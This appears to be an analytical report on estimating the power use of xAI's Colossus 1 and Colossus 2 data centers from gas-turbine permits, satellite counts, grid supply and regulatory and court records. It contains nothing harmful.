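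The simplest explanation is that the turbines were running below full power. If the site needed 389 MW and the grid supplied 150 MW, the turbines had to produce only 239 MW, about 60% of the combined rating of the 33 that were hot. If the grid supplied only 50 MW, they would have run at about 85%. If only 150,000 chips were working and the grid supplied 150 MW, they would have run at 36%. A thermal camera would show hot exhaust at all three power levels.

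Running many turbines at part load would have left spare capacity for breakdowns and reduced each turbine's share of the sudden power swings in AI training. With 200,000 chips, a drop of 2 kW per eight-chip server would cut the load by 50 MW, or about 1.5 MW per turbine if 33 were running and 3.3 MW if 15 were.

There is some evidence that these swings were a serious problem at Colossus. According to a CNBC documentary summarized in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), the data center's load was "blowing out" the gas turbines. Because this account is second-hand, it is weak evidence of how often the turbines failed or how xAI ran them.

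The number of cold turbines is a poor measure of spare capacity. Only two of the 35 were cold, and about two would normally be out of service if each were available 95% of the time. xAI seems to have run nearly every turbine that worked, and the spare capacity was in the unused output of the hot ones.

The turbines and the grid also supplied many of the same chips, one after the other. The temporary turbines powered the first phase of the cluster until the grid connection was ready, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). Both were available for a short time, and adding their capacities together for that period counts part of the load twice.

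This may be why the turbines alone give a better estimate than the turbines and grid combined. Dividing the full 421 MW by 1.4 gives 301 MW of IT power, only 8% above Epoch AI's figure. The fleet was large enough to run nearly the whole cluster before the new substation was connected. It could also have carried most of the load if the grid failed, or when the utility used its right to make xAI cut consumption when demand was high.

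Counting batteries as supply could make the overestimate worse. The chamber said in May that xAI had installed 150 MW of Tesla Megapacks, large batteries that would help the site keep running during outages and periods of high demand. Adding them to the high April estimate would give 697 MW of supply and 498 MW of IT power, 79% above Epoch AI's figure.

Cleanview gives a different figure of 324 MW for 168 Megapacks in May 2025, or about 1.9 MW per battery. Its mid-2026 figures of 119 batteries and 120 MW imply about 1 MW each. A battery's power rating depends on how quickly it is designed to discharge, so counting batteries in a photograph gives only a wide range for their total power.

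### The July permit and the removal of the temporary turbines

In May 2025 the chamber said that xAI would spend the next two months removing the temporary turbines that had powered the first phase. About half of the operating turbines would stay to power the second phase until another substation was ready, and would then become backup. Half of the 33 hot turbines, at the average rating, plus 150 MW from the grid would supply about 349 MW. That gives 249 MW of IT power, 10% below Epoch AI's figure, so the chamber's account is roughly consistent with the size of the cluster.

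The number of turbines fell less steadily than the announcement suggested. When the NAACP threatened to sue on June 17, it said new satellite images showed that xAI had removed some smaller turbines but added three larger ones. Three new SMT-130s, at 16.5 MW each, would provide almost as much capacity as six 8.7 MW turbines, so the number of turbines can fall while total capacity barely changes.

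Thermal images from July 1 showed 24 turbines still on the site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. The next day the health department approved the permit for 15, which left at least nine turbines uncovered. The permit required xAI to track startups and shutdowns, so records of the 15 turbines' operation should exist.

Adding the 150 MW of grid power to the permitted turbine capacity gives an estimate of 284 MW of IT power, close to the 278 MW that Epoch AI estimates for early July. Later that month xAI added 30,000 B200s, raising Epoch AI's estimate to 340 MW and the facility's peak demand to about 476 MW. With 150 MW from the grid, the turbines would have had to supply 326 MW, more than the 15 permitted turbines could produce. If all 24 turbines were still there, they would have needed to average 13.6 MW each, which is possible because the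 newer ones were larger.

Accounts differ on when xAI removed the temporary turbines. The law center says xAI removed them after the June notice, while the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* says xAI removed them only after getting the permit. The July 1 images suggest both are partly right, because some turbines were gone by then but at least nine remained. By the end of the summer, the permitted turbines and TVA were supplying the site, according to a legal notice published by Earthjustice.

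Epoch AI's figures for September and October are consistent with the removal. They drop to 268 MW of IT power, or about 375 MW for the whole facility, which the 15 turbines and 150 MW of grid power could just supply. For those months, Epoch AI cites evidence that another substation was not yet connected and that xAI had taken away some chillers while it added cooling towers. Its sources also include the July permit, so the match isn't an independent check.

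### Who disclosed what

xAI's consultant told a webinar that "temporary sources can be in place for up to 364 days a year" without a permit, according to Willison. The consultant was talking about the 35 turbines already on the site, so xAI's side did not dispute that number.

The health department's director said the agency had no jurisdiction over the temporary turbines, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams, which cites The Daily Memphian. When the law center objected to the permit, the department replied that the temporary turbines were not relevant to an application for 15 permanent ones, the Memphis Flyer reported. The department also said the permanent turbines met all federal, state and local requirements, according to the Tri-State Defender.

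Critics said the public had not been told enough or early enough. State representative Justin J. Pearson objected that local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, according to Inside Climate News' *In South Memphis, Elon Musk’s Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits*. The chamber's Bobby White defended the secrecy, saying that "confidentiality is a hallmark of economic development", and repeated the claim that only 15 turbines were operational.

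Fortune (2025) reported that the law center disputed the exemption and that one of its lawyers said more than 364 days had passed anyway. The law center appealed the permit and the department's treatment of the temporary turbines. In December 2025 the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeals as moot, although several members had expressed concern about the department's decisions.

The department's approach also left little to obtain through a records request. In August 2024, the department said it had no written records of the turbines.

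### The site in 2026

In April 2026, Shelby County Health Department's *PUBLIC NOTICE* (2026) announced a request to convert the construction permit into an operating permit and cut the number of SMT-130s from 15 to 12. The applicant is CTC Property LLC, so a search for "xAI" could miss the request. Cleanview counted 12 SMT-130s in a satellite image from May 13, with a combined capacity of about 198 MW.

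Cleanview also concluded from satellite images that the second new substation was complete, bringing the grid supply to 300 MW. Epoch AI saw cables connecting this substation to the building in February 2026. It calls the substation the third because it also counts the older one. Together the grid and the turbines can supply about 498 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that is enough for 356 MW of IT power, 5% more than Epoch AI's current estimate of 340 MW. The turbines alone would support only 141 MW of IT power.

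The chamber had said the turbines would become backup once this substation was connected. But 340 MW of IT power is more than the grid supplies, even before cooling. At peak, the whole facility would need about 176 MW from other sources, which would take 11 of the 12 turbines. On a 35°C day, when each turbine loses about 14% of its output, all 12 would supply only about 170 MW. The batteries could cover the gap for a while.

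The turbines might still run only occasionally, because AI data centers usually draw less than their peak. At 60% of peak, the facility would need about 286 MW, which the grid could supply alone, while at 80% it would need 381 MW. The startup records that the permit requires should show which load is closer to normal.

SpaceXAI owns the chips, but Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of the site's computing capacity. Anthropic put that capacity at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, which roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate. The operating permit application is in the name of a property company and doesn't list the owner or user of the chips.

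## Colossus 2 and its power plant in Southaven: comparing the permit, the turbine counts and the cluster

Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in the Memphis area, runs on gas turbines about a mile away in Mississippi. It is a simpler test of permit-based estimates than Colossus 1, where the grid supplied an uncertain share of the load. Cleanview reports that Colossus 2 had no utility power as of mid-May 2026, and xAI said that month that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. Even so, an analyst that summer could have estimated the cluster's IT power at about 350 MW or nearly 1,270 MW, or somewhere in between, depending on which list of turbines they used.

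### One project in two states

The data center is at 5420 Tulane Road in Whitehaven, a neighborhood of Memphis. Its turbines are across the state border at 2875 Stanton Road South in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant, and power lines connect the two sites. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) therefore handles the air permits.

The applicant is xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech LLC, which bought the Southaven site on July 16, 2025, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center. The subsidiary is registered in Wyoming, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the turbines. Brent Mayo appears in the state's correspondence as both xAI's vice president of operations and an authorized signatory for MZX Tech. Searching for an officer's name can link permit files when the company names don't match.

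The plant may also supply a second data center. xAI has another building, which the complaint calls Colossus 3, at 2400 Stateline Road West in Southaven, about 0.8 miles from the turbines. As of April 2026, the company had not publicly explained how it would power that building. If the turbines supply both data centers, an estimate based on their total capacity will overstate the size of Colossus 2.

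### The Tulane Road document

The first document to describe a power plant for Colossus 2 placed it at the Tulane Road site rather than in Southaven. The document was a modeling protocol that Trinity Consultants, working for xAI, sent EPA in March 2025. Applicants often file such a protocol before a permit application to show how they will calculate the plant's effect on air quality. *XAI wants to bring more gas turbines to Memphis* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that the law center obtained the protocol through a federal records request. The protocol described a data center that would "produce its own electricity" from 1.56 GW of turbines.

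Generating that much would take 40 to 90 turbines, depending on the model, so the consultant was apparently considering turbines of about 17 to 39 MW each. xAI said it had no plans to install turbines at Tulane Road and built the plant in Southaven instead.

The turbines were in Southaven, across the state line from Tulane Road, but the protocol was still a good early clue to the project's scale. By July 2026 the Southaven fleet had a capacity of 1,776 MW, only 14% more than the protocol had described 16 months earlier. An analyst who also counted the protocol's 1.56 GW as a separate plant would have double counted, because both figures were for turbines serving the same data center.

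### Counting the temporary turbines

On July 25, 2025, xAI emailed MDEQ about using portable turbines while it built a permanent plant. Four days later, the agency replied in *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (Whitlock, 2025) that the turbines didn't need permits as long as each one stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. The letter doesn't give the number of turbines or their capacity, so even someone who obtained it immediately would have learned only that xAI planned to use turbines.

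The first three turbines arrived on August 1. On August 18 the consultant told the state to expect 16 turbines, and the planned number rose to 17 by September 6, 18 by September 10 and 27 on December 11. The law center says the first public sign of the turbines came in November, when neighbors began complaining about the noise.

The best record of the fleet is the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), an agreement between the state and MZX Tech to retire the turbines. They signed it in July 2026, almost a year after the first turbines arrived. Its appendix lists 69 turbines, with the model, nameplate capacity, expected output, arrival date and retirement date of each. The last column of the table shows a running total of these entries by arrival date, for comparison with earlier counts.

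| Date | Turbines counted | Reported capacity | Who counted | Inventory at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 18 | 400.5 MW | xAI's consultant | 18 turbines, 405 MW |
| January 2026 | 27 | 495 MW | xAI's consultant and the plaintiffs | 27 turbines, 576 MW |
| April 14, 2026 | 33 | Not given | The plaintiffs | 37 turbines, 876 MW |
| Around May 1, 2026 | 46 | About 1,000 MW | MDEQ | 45 turbines, 1,081 MW |
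| May 13, 2026 | 59 | About 1,300 MW | Cleanview, by satellite | 58 turbines, 1,461 MW |
| July 14, 2026 | 59 | Not given | Reuters, from emails | 67 turbines, 1,716 MW |
| Late July 2026 | 69 | 1,775 MW | MDEQ | 69 turbines, 1,776 MW |

The turbine counts differ mostly because they were made on different dates. Between March 24 and May 9, 2026, 31 turbines with a combined capacity of 885 MW arrived, so a count could be ten or more too low within two weeks. The regulator's count of 46 fits the very start of May, since the inventory lists 45 turbines on May 1 and 51 on May 2.

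The complaint in the lawsuit covers only the first 27 turbines, although Cleanview reports that the plaintiffs believed there were 33 on the site when they sued. The count of 33 matches the inventory for March 25, which includes six large turbines added after the first 27.

The count of 59 turbines that Reuters published in July was also out of date. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, notes that the figure came from emails between regulators and the company's representatives. It matches the inventory for June 9, and eight more turbines had arrived by the time the story appeared. The company had publicly acknowledged only 27, in January.

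### Why the megawatts disagree

The capacity figures also differ because they mix two kinds of rating. The inventory lists each turbine's nameplate capacity and its "expected local power output", which are 16.48 MW and 13 MW for the SMT-130. According to the order, the local figures assume 59°F, the standard rating temperature, so heat can't explain the 21% gap, and the appendix gives no other reason.

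The 400.5 MW total for the first 18 turbines is evidently nameplate capacity, since seven SMT-130s at 16.5 MW make 115.5 MW, leaving exactly 285 MW for the other 11. The 495 MW total for 27 turbines uses the lower local ratings instead. Subtracting the first total from the second would therefore give an average of 10.5 MW for the nine added turbines, less than the output of any turbine on the site. Their nameplate capacity is 170 MW, or about 19 MW each.

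Cleanview's satellite count for May 13 differed from the inventory by one turbine, but its capacity estimate was 11% lower, averaging 22 MW per turbine compared with 25 MW in the inventory. Estimates of 1.5 GW for the same month are closer to the nameplate total. Capacity was harder to determine from above than the number of turbines, because the same trailer-mounted model can be rated at 20, 25 or 30 MW depending on its version.

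Misidentifying the turbine model can cause a larger error. Cleanview's timeline shows seven Titan 350s running at Southaven in September 2025, but the inventory lists seven SMT-130s, which are portable Titan 130s. Counting them as Titan 350s, at 35 MW each, would overstate the site's capacity by about 130 MW.

### The permit for 41 other turbines

In March 2026 Mississippi gave MZX Tech a permit for a permanent plant on the same site. The permit covers three models, according to Cleanview:

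| Model | Number | Rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 130 | 17 | 16.5 MW | 280.5 MW |
| Solar Titan 350 | 16 | 35 MW | 560 MW |
| ProEnergy PE6000 | 8 | 50 MW | 400 MW |
| All | 41 | | 1,240.5 MW |

Most accounts round the plant's capacity to 1.2 GW, and the greenhouse gas estimate in the permit application supports that figure. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* gives the estimate as more than 6 million tons a year. At 208 MW per million tons, 6 million tons corresponds to 1,248 MW. The estimate therefore appears to include all 41 turbines running at nearly full output, with no spares.

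The permit's limit on nitrogen oxides would have been a much worse guide. The permitted plant has more than twice the capacity of the first 27 temporary turbines, but the complaint gives the limit as 423 tons a year, about a quarter of the 1,700 tons it estimates for those turbines. The permanent turbines must have strict emission controls, while in the temporary fleet only the SMT-130s have SCR.

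The permit doesn't cover any of the temporary turbines. The NAACP objected in its *Comment on Draft Clean Air Act Prevention of Significant Deterioration Construction Permit* that the draft left out the 27 already on the site. The omission also makes satellite images harder to check against the permit, because an analyst who recognized the model could easily count the site's 14 temporary SMT-130s as 14 of the 17 permitted Titan 130s. In mid-May 2026, Cleanview found that none of the 41 permitted turbines was in place.

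The permanent turbines in the permit are meant to replace the temporary ones, so the combined capacity of about 3 GW would apply only while both are installed.

### Turbines on order

SpaceX's turbine purchases are a clue to its plans after the temporary fleet. According to Cleanview, the company disclosed in its prospectus that it had agreed on April 30, 2026 to buy mobile gas turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. Earlier that year it had agreed to buy other turbines for $925 million through 2029.

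These amounts are hard to convert into extra megawatts because a price doesn't show how many turbines the company bought, or whether some were already at Southaven under rental contracts. The rental company Solaris Energy Infrastructure has committed about 1,140 MW to xAI, so a purchase could turn rented capacity into owned capacity without adding any turbines. Some of the purchased turbines may have been new to the site, since 15 turbines arrived in the nine days after the April agreement.

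The company's largest order is for five 380 MW turbines, 1.9 GW in total, from the Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility. Each is more than seven times as large as any turbine in the Southaven permit, so they would need a new permit. An application for one would be the first permit evidence of where the company plans to install them.

### Comparing the estimates with the cluster

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 946 MW of IT power on June 15, 2026. The table shows the IT power an analyst would have estimated from each list of turbines, assuming a peak PUE of 1.4 and no spares.

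| Basis | Capacity | Estimated IT power | Difference from 946 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 turbines that xAI acknowledged | 495 MW | 354 MW | 63% too low |
| 41-turbine permit | 1,240 MW | 886 MW | 6% too low |
| 60 turbines on site on June 15 | 1,506 MW | 1,076 MW | 14% too high |
| Tulane Road document | 1,560 MW | 1,114 MW | 18% too high |
| 69 turbines on site in late July | 1,775 MW | 1,268 MW | 34% too high |

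The permit gives the closest estimate, but only by coincidence. None of its turbines were on the site a month earlier, and it did not cover the machines powering the chips. It would have given a poor estimate at almost any other time. In January, when the company was seeking the permit, the cluster had 239 MW of IT power, only about a quarter of what the permitted turbines could support.

The 60-turbine estimate is the best one to use because it describes the equipment on the site on the right date. At a PUE of 1.4, the cluster would need 1,324 MW at peak, leaving 182 MW of nameplate capacity spare, or about six 30 MW turbines.

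That margin is thin for a site with no grid connection, and it disappears in hot weather. The inventory's expected output for those 60 turbines is 1,432 MW at 59°F. At 95°F, the turbines might lose 14% of that and deliver about 1,230 MW, less than the cluster would need. So the peak PUE may be lower than 1.4, the cluster may be smaller than 946 MW, or the chips may not all reach full power together. Batteries could also cover a short gap.

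Epoch AI bases its 946 MW figure mainly on the power figures in SpaceX's prospectus, including an expansion of "over 400" megawatts that it believes was finished by June. The cluster could be somewhat smaller, since Epoch AI also estimated about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the turbines. Because Epoch AI used the turbines as a check, its figure isn't fully independent of the counts in the table.

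Actual use was even lower, with the fleet averaging about 617 MW in June. That was 47% of the cluster's estimated peak, below the usual 60% to 80%. Installed chips that were not yet running workloads could explain much of the difference, since Anthropic only began using Colossus 2 that month.

Cleanview describes Colossus 2 as housing roughly 550,000 GB200s and GB300s, but the figures in SpaceX's prospectus add up to 440,000. Dividing Epoch AI's 946 MW of IT power by 440,000 gives 2.15 kW per chip. At that rate, 550,000 chips would need about 1,180 MW of IT power and 1,660 MW for the whole facility, more than the turbines on the site in May could produce. The 550,000 figure is therefore more likely to be a planned total.

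### How the turbines and chips grew

The turbines exceeded the cluster's needs by very different amounts as the site grew.

| Date | Turbines | Nameplate capacity | Estimated IT power | Epoch AI's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 18 | 405 MW | 290 MW | 239 MW | 21% too high |
| January 13, 2026 | 27 | 576 MW | 411 MW | 239 MW | 72% too high |
| April 6, 2026 | 37 | 876 MW | 626 MW | 490 MW | 28% too high |
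| June 15, 2026 | 60 | 1,506 MW | 1,076 MW | 946 MW | 14% too high |

The gap was largest in January because the company had brought in turbines before the next group of chips was running. Satellite images from that month showed cooling equipment for the expansion still under construction. The extra turbines were a sign that the cluster was about to grow, but an analyst who assumed they were already powering chips would have overestimated its size.

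Nine of the 69 turbines in the July fleet, totaling 270 MW, arrived between July 9 and 15, and 11 of the oldest, totaling 290 MW, were due to shut down in late August. The new turbines look like replacements that overlapped with the old ones for about a month, although the company may also have been hurrying to meet a July 15 cutoff for new arrivals. The 58 turbines remaining after the August shutdowns could support about 1,060 MW of IT power, 12% above Epoch AI's figure.

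Counting hot turbines in thermal images would have led to an underestimate of Colossus 2's size, although the same method had led to an overestimate at Colossus 1. On October 31, 2025, at least nine of the 18 turbines were running, according to the complaint. The plaintiffs could identify five as SMT-130s, which have round exhaust stacks when seen from the air, and four as the larger TM2500s, which have rectangular ones. At full nameplate capacity, those nine would produce about 200 MW, enough for about 145 MW of IT power, which is about 40% below Epoch AI's figure for the month.

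### What the lawsuit disclosed

The NAACP's April 14, 2026 lawsuit against xAI and MZX Tech made much of the early turbine record easy to find. The exhibits include the consultant's emails to MDEQ, which give the turbines' models, delivery dates and exhaust controls. A public records request could have produced the same emails months earlier.

The two sides agree that the turbines had no permits but disagree about whether they needed any. The NAACP argues that a turbine on a trailer is still stationary under federal rules, because it doesn't move while it runs. It adds that Mississippi's rules exempt "mobile sources" but not temporary ones. It also cites the concrete pads, transformers and gas lines at the site as evidence that the company is there for the long term. In its complaint, the NAACP asks the court to stop the turbines until they have permits, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426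 a day for each violation.

xAI had told MDEQ in July 2025 that running the turbines without permits was "allowed", and the agency agreed. The company's position didn't change after EPA's January 2026 rule, which went against the exemption. When the plaintiffs asked in May for an order shutting the turbines down at once, the company answered that its data centers depended on them.

Gaffney reports in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash* that in June the Justice Department moved to join the case and asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official stated under oath that Grok, the company's chatbot, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Pentagon was also a customer, with a contract worth up to $200 million.

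An analyst could confirm from the company's argument that the turbines were the main supply and not a backup, which the permit exemption alone could not show.

### The July removal agreement

Under the agreed order, MZX Tech could not bring more temporary turbines to the site after July 15, 2026, and each existing turbine must stop running by a set date, for most 12 months after it arrived. Thirteen of the 14 SMT-130s may run longer, until December 31, 2026, because supply problems delayed some of the permanent turbines. The fourteenth has the same deadline, which is within 12 months of its arrival in January. The oldest three get an extension of five months, the same limit that Rozier (2026) reports in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*.

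In the order, the state and the company agree that running the turbines without permits did not violate Mississippi's rules. The Memphis Flyer reported that SpaceXAI described the agreement as part of its move to permanent power and said all the temporary turbines would be gone by July 2027. Environmental groups said the agreement would allow another year of "illegal air pollution", according to the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*.

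The order also creates better records than the exemption did. MZX Tech must report every two weeks which turbines it has shut down. It must also test the exhaust of the 14 SMT-130s and then send the state their temperature and pressure readings every two weeks. A records request for these reports could show which turbines are still in use, without another flight over the site.

The first retirements appear to have followed the schedule. The inventory lists 11 turbines due to stop between August 18 and 28. Bennett (2026) reported on August 31, in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*, that the company had powered down 11. Since the order only requires a turbine to stop running by its date, a satellite image could still show it afterwards.

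### The autumn rulings

In October, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the lawsuit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 30 she refused the company's request to dismiss the case. She found that "the combustion turbines are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air plan, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

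That finding conflicts with the legal basis of MDEQ's 2025 letter and the removal agreement, both of which treat the turbines as mobile sources. It did not settle whether the company had broken the law, and the case continues. If the plaintiffs win, the company may have to seek permits for any temporary turbines still running, and those turbines would then appear in an ordinary permit file.

In April, the law center appealed the permanent plant's permit, arguing that faulty data understated the pollution. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the state's permit board upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10. The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* says the regulator ruled in favor of itself. The decision did not change the list of 41 turbines.

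In November, Mississippi alleged in a separate enforcement case that a SpaceXAI subsidiary had started building its Southaven data center without water permits. *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the company was cooperating. The case includes no turbine count, but it is evidence that work has begun on another building that could share the plant's power.

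### What is installed now

The first permitted turbines have arrived. *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* (Tom's Hardware, November 3, 2026) reported that xAI was using eight turbines converted from jet engines, and *AI data centres are bringing old aircraft engines back to life* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the same number. These are almost certainly the permit's eight PE6000s, which ProEnergy builds from used aircraft engines. If so, about 400 MW, or roughly a third of the permitted 1,240 MW, was in place.

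In early December the removal schedule still allowed 58 temporary turbines to run, with a nameplate capacity of 1,486 MW. The eight permanent turbines bring the site's maximum to about 1,890 MW, enough for 1,350 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.4. The actual capacity may be lower, because the company can retire turbines early as their replacements start up. The reports it sends the state every two weeks should show whether it has done so.

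Under the schedule, 42 temporary turbines totaling 1,200 MW will remain after December 31. These and the eight permanent turbines could support about 1,140 MW of IT power. Epoch AI projects that the cluster will reach 1,531 MW of IT power by late February 2027. The whole facility would then need about 2,140 MW, so the company would have to install at least another 540 MW of capacity by that date or get power from elsewhere.

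The last temporary turbine must stop by July 14, 2027. The 41 permitted turbines could then support 886 MW of IT power even with all of them running, which is less than the cluster's estimated size in June 2026. Unless the company plans to shrink the cluster, it will need more power than its permit covers. That power could come from the Doosan turbines or from the grid, since the Memphis utility was studying options from 260 MW to 1.1 GW for Colossus 2 in May 2025.
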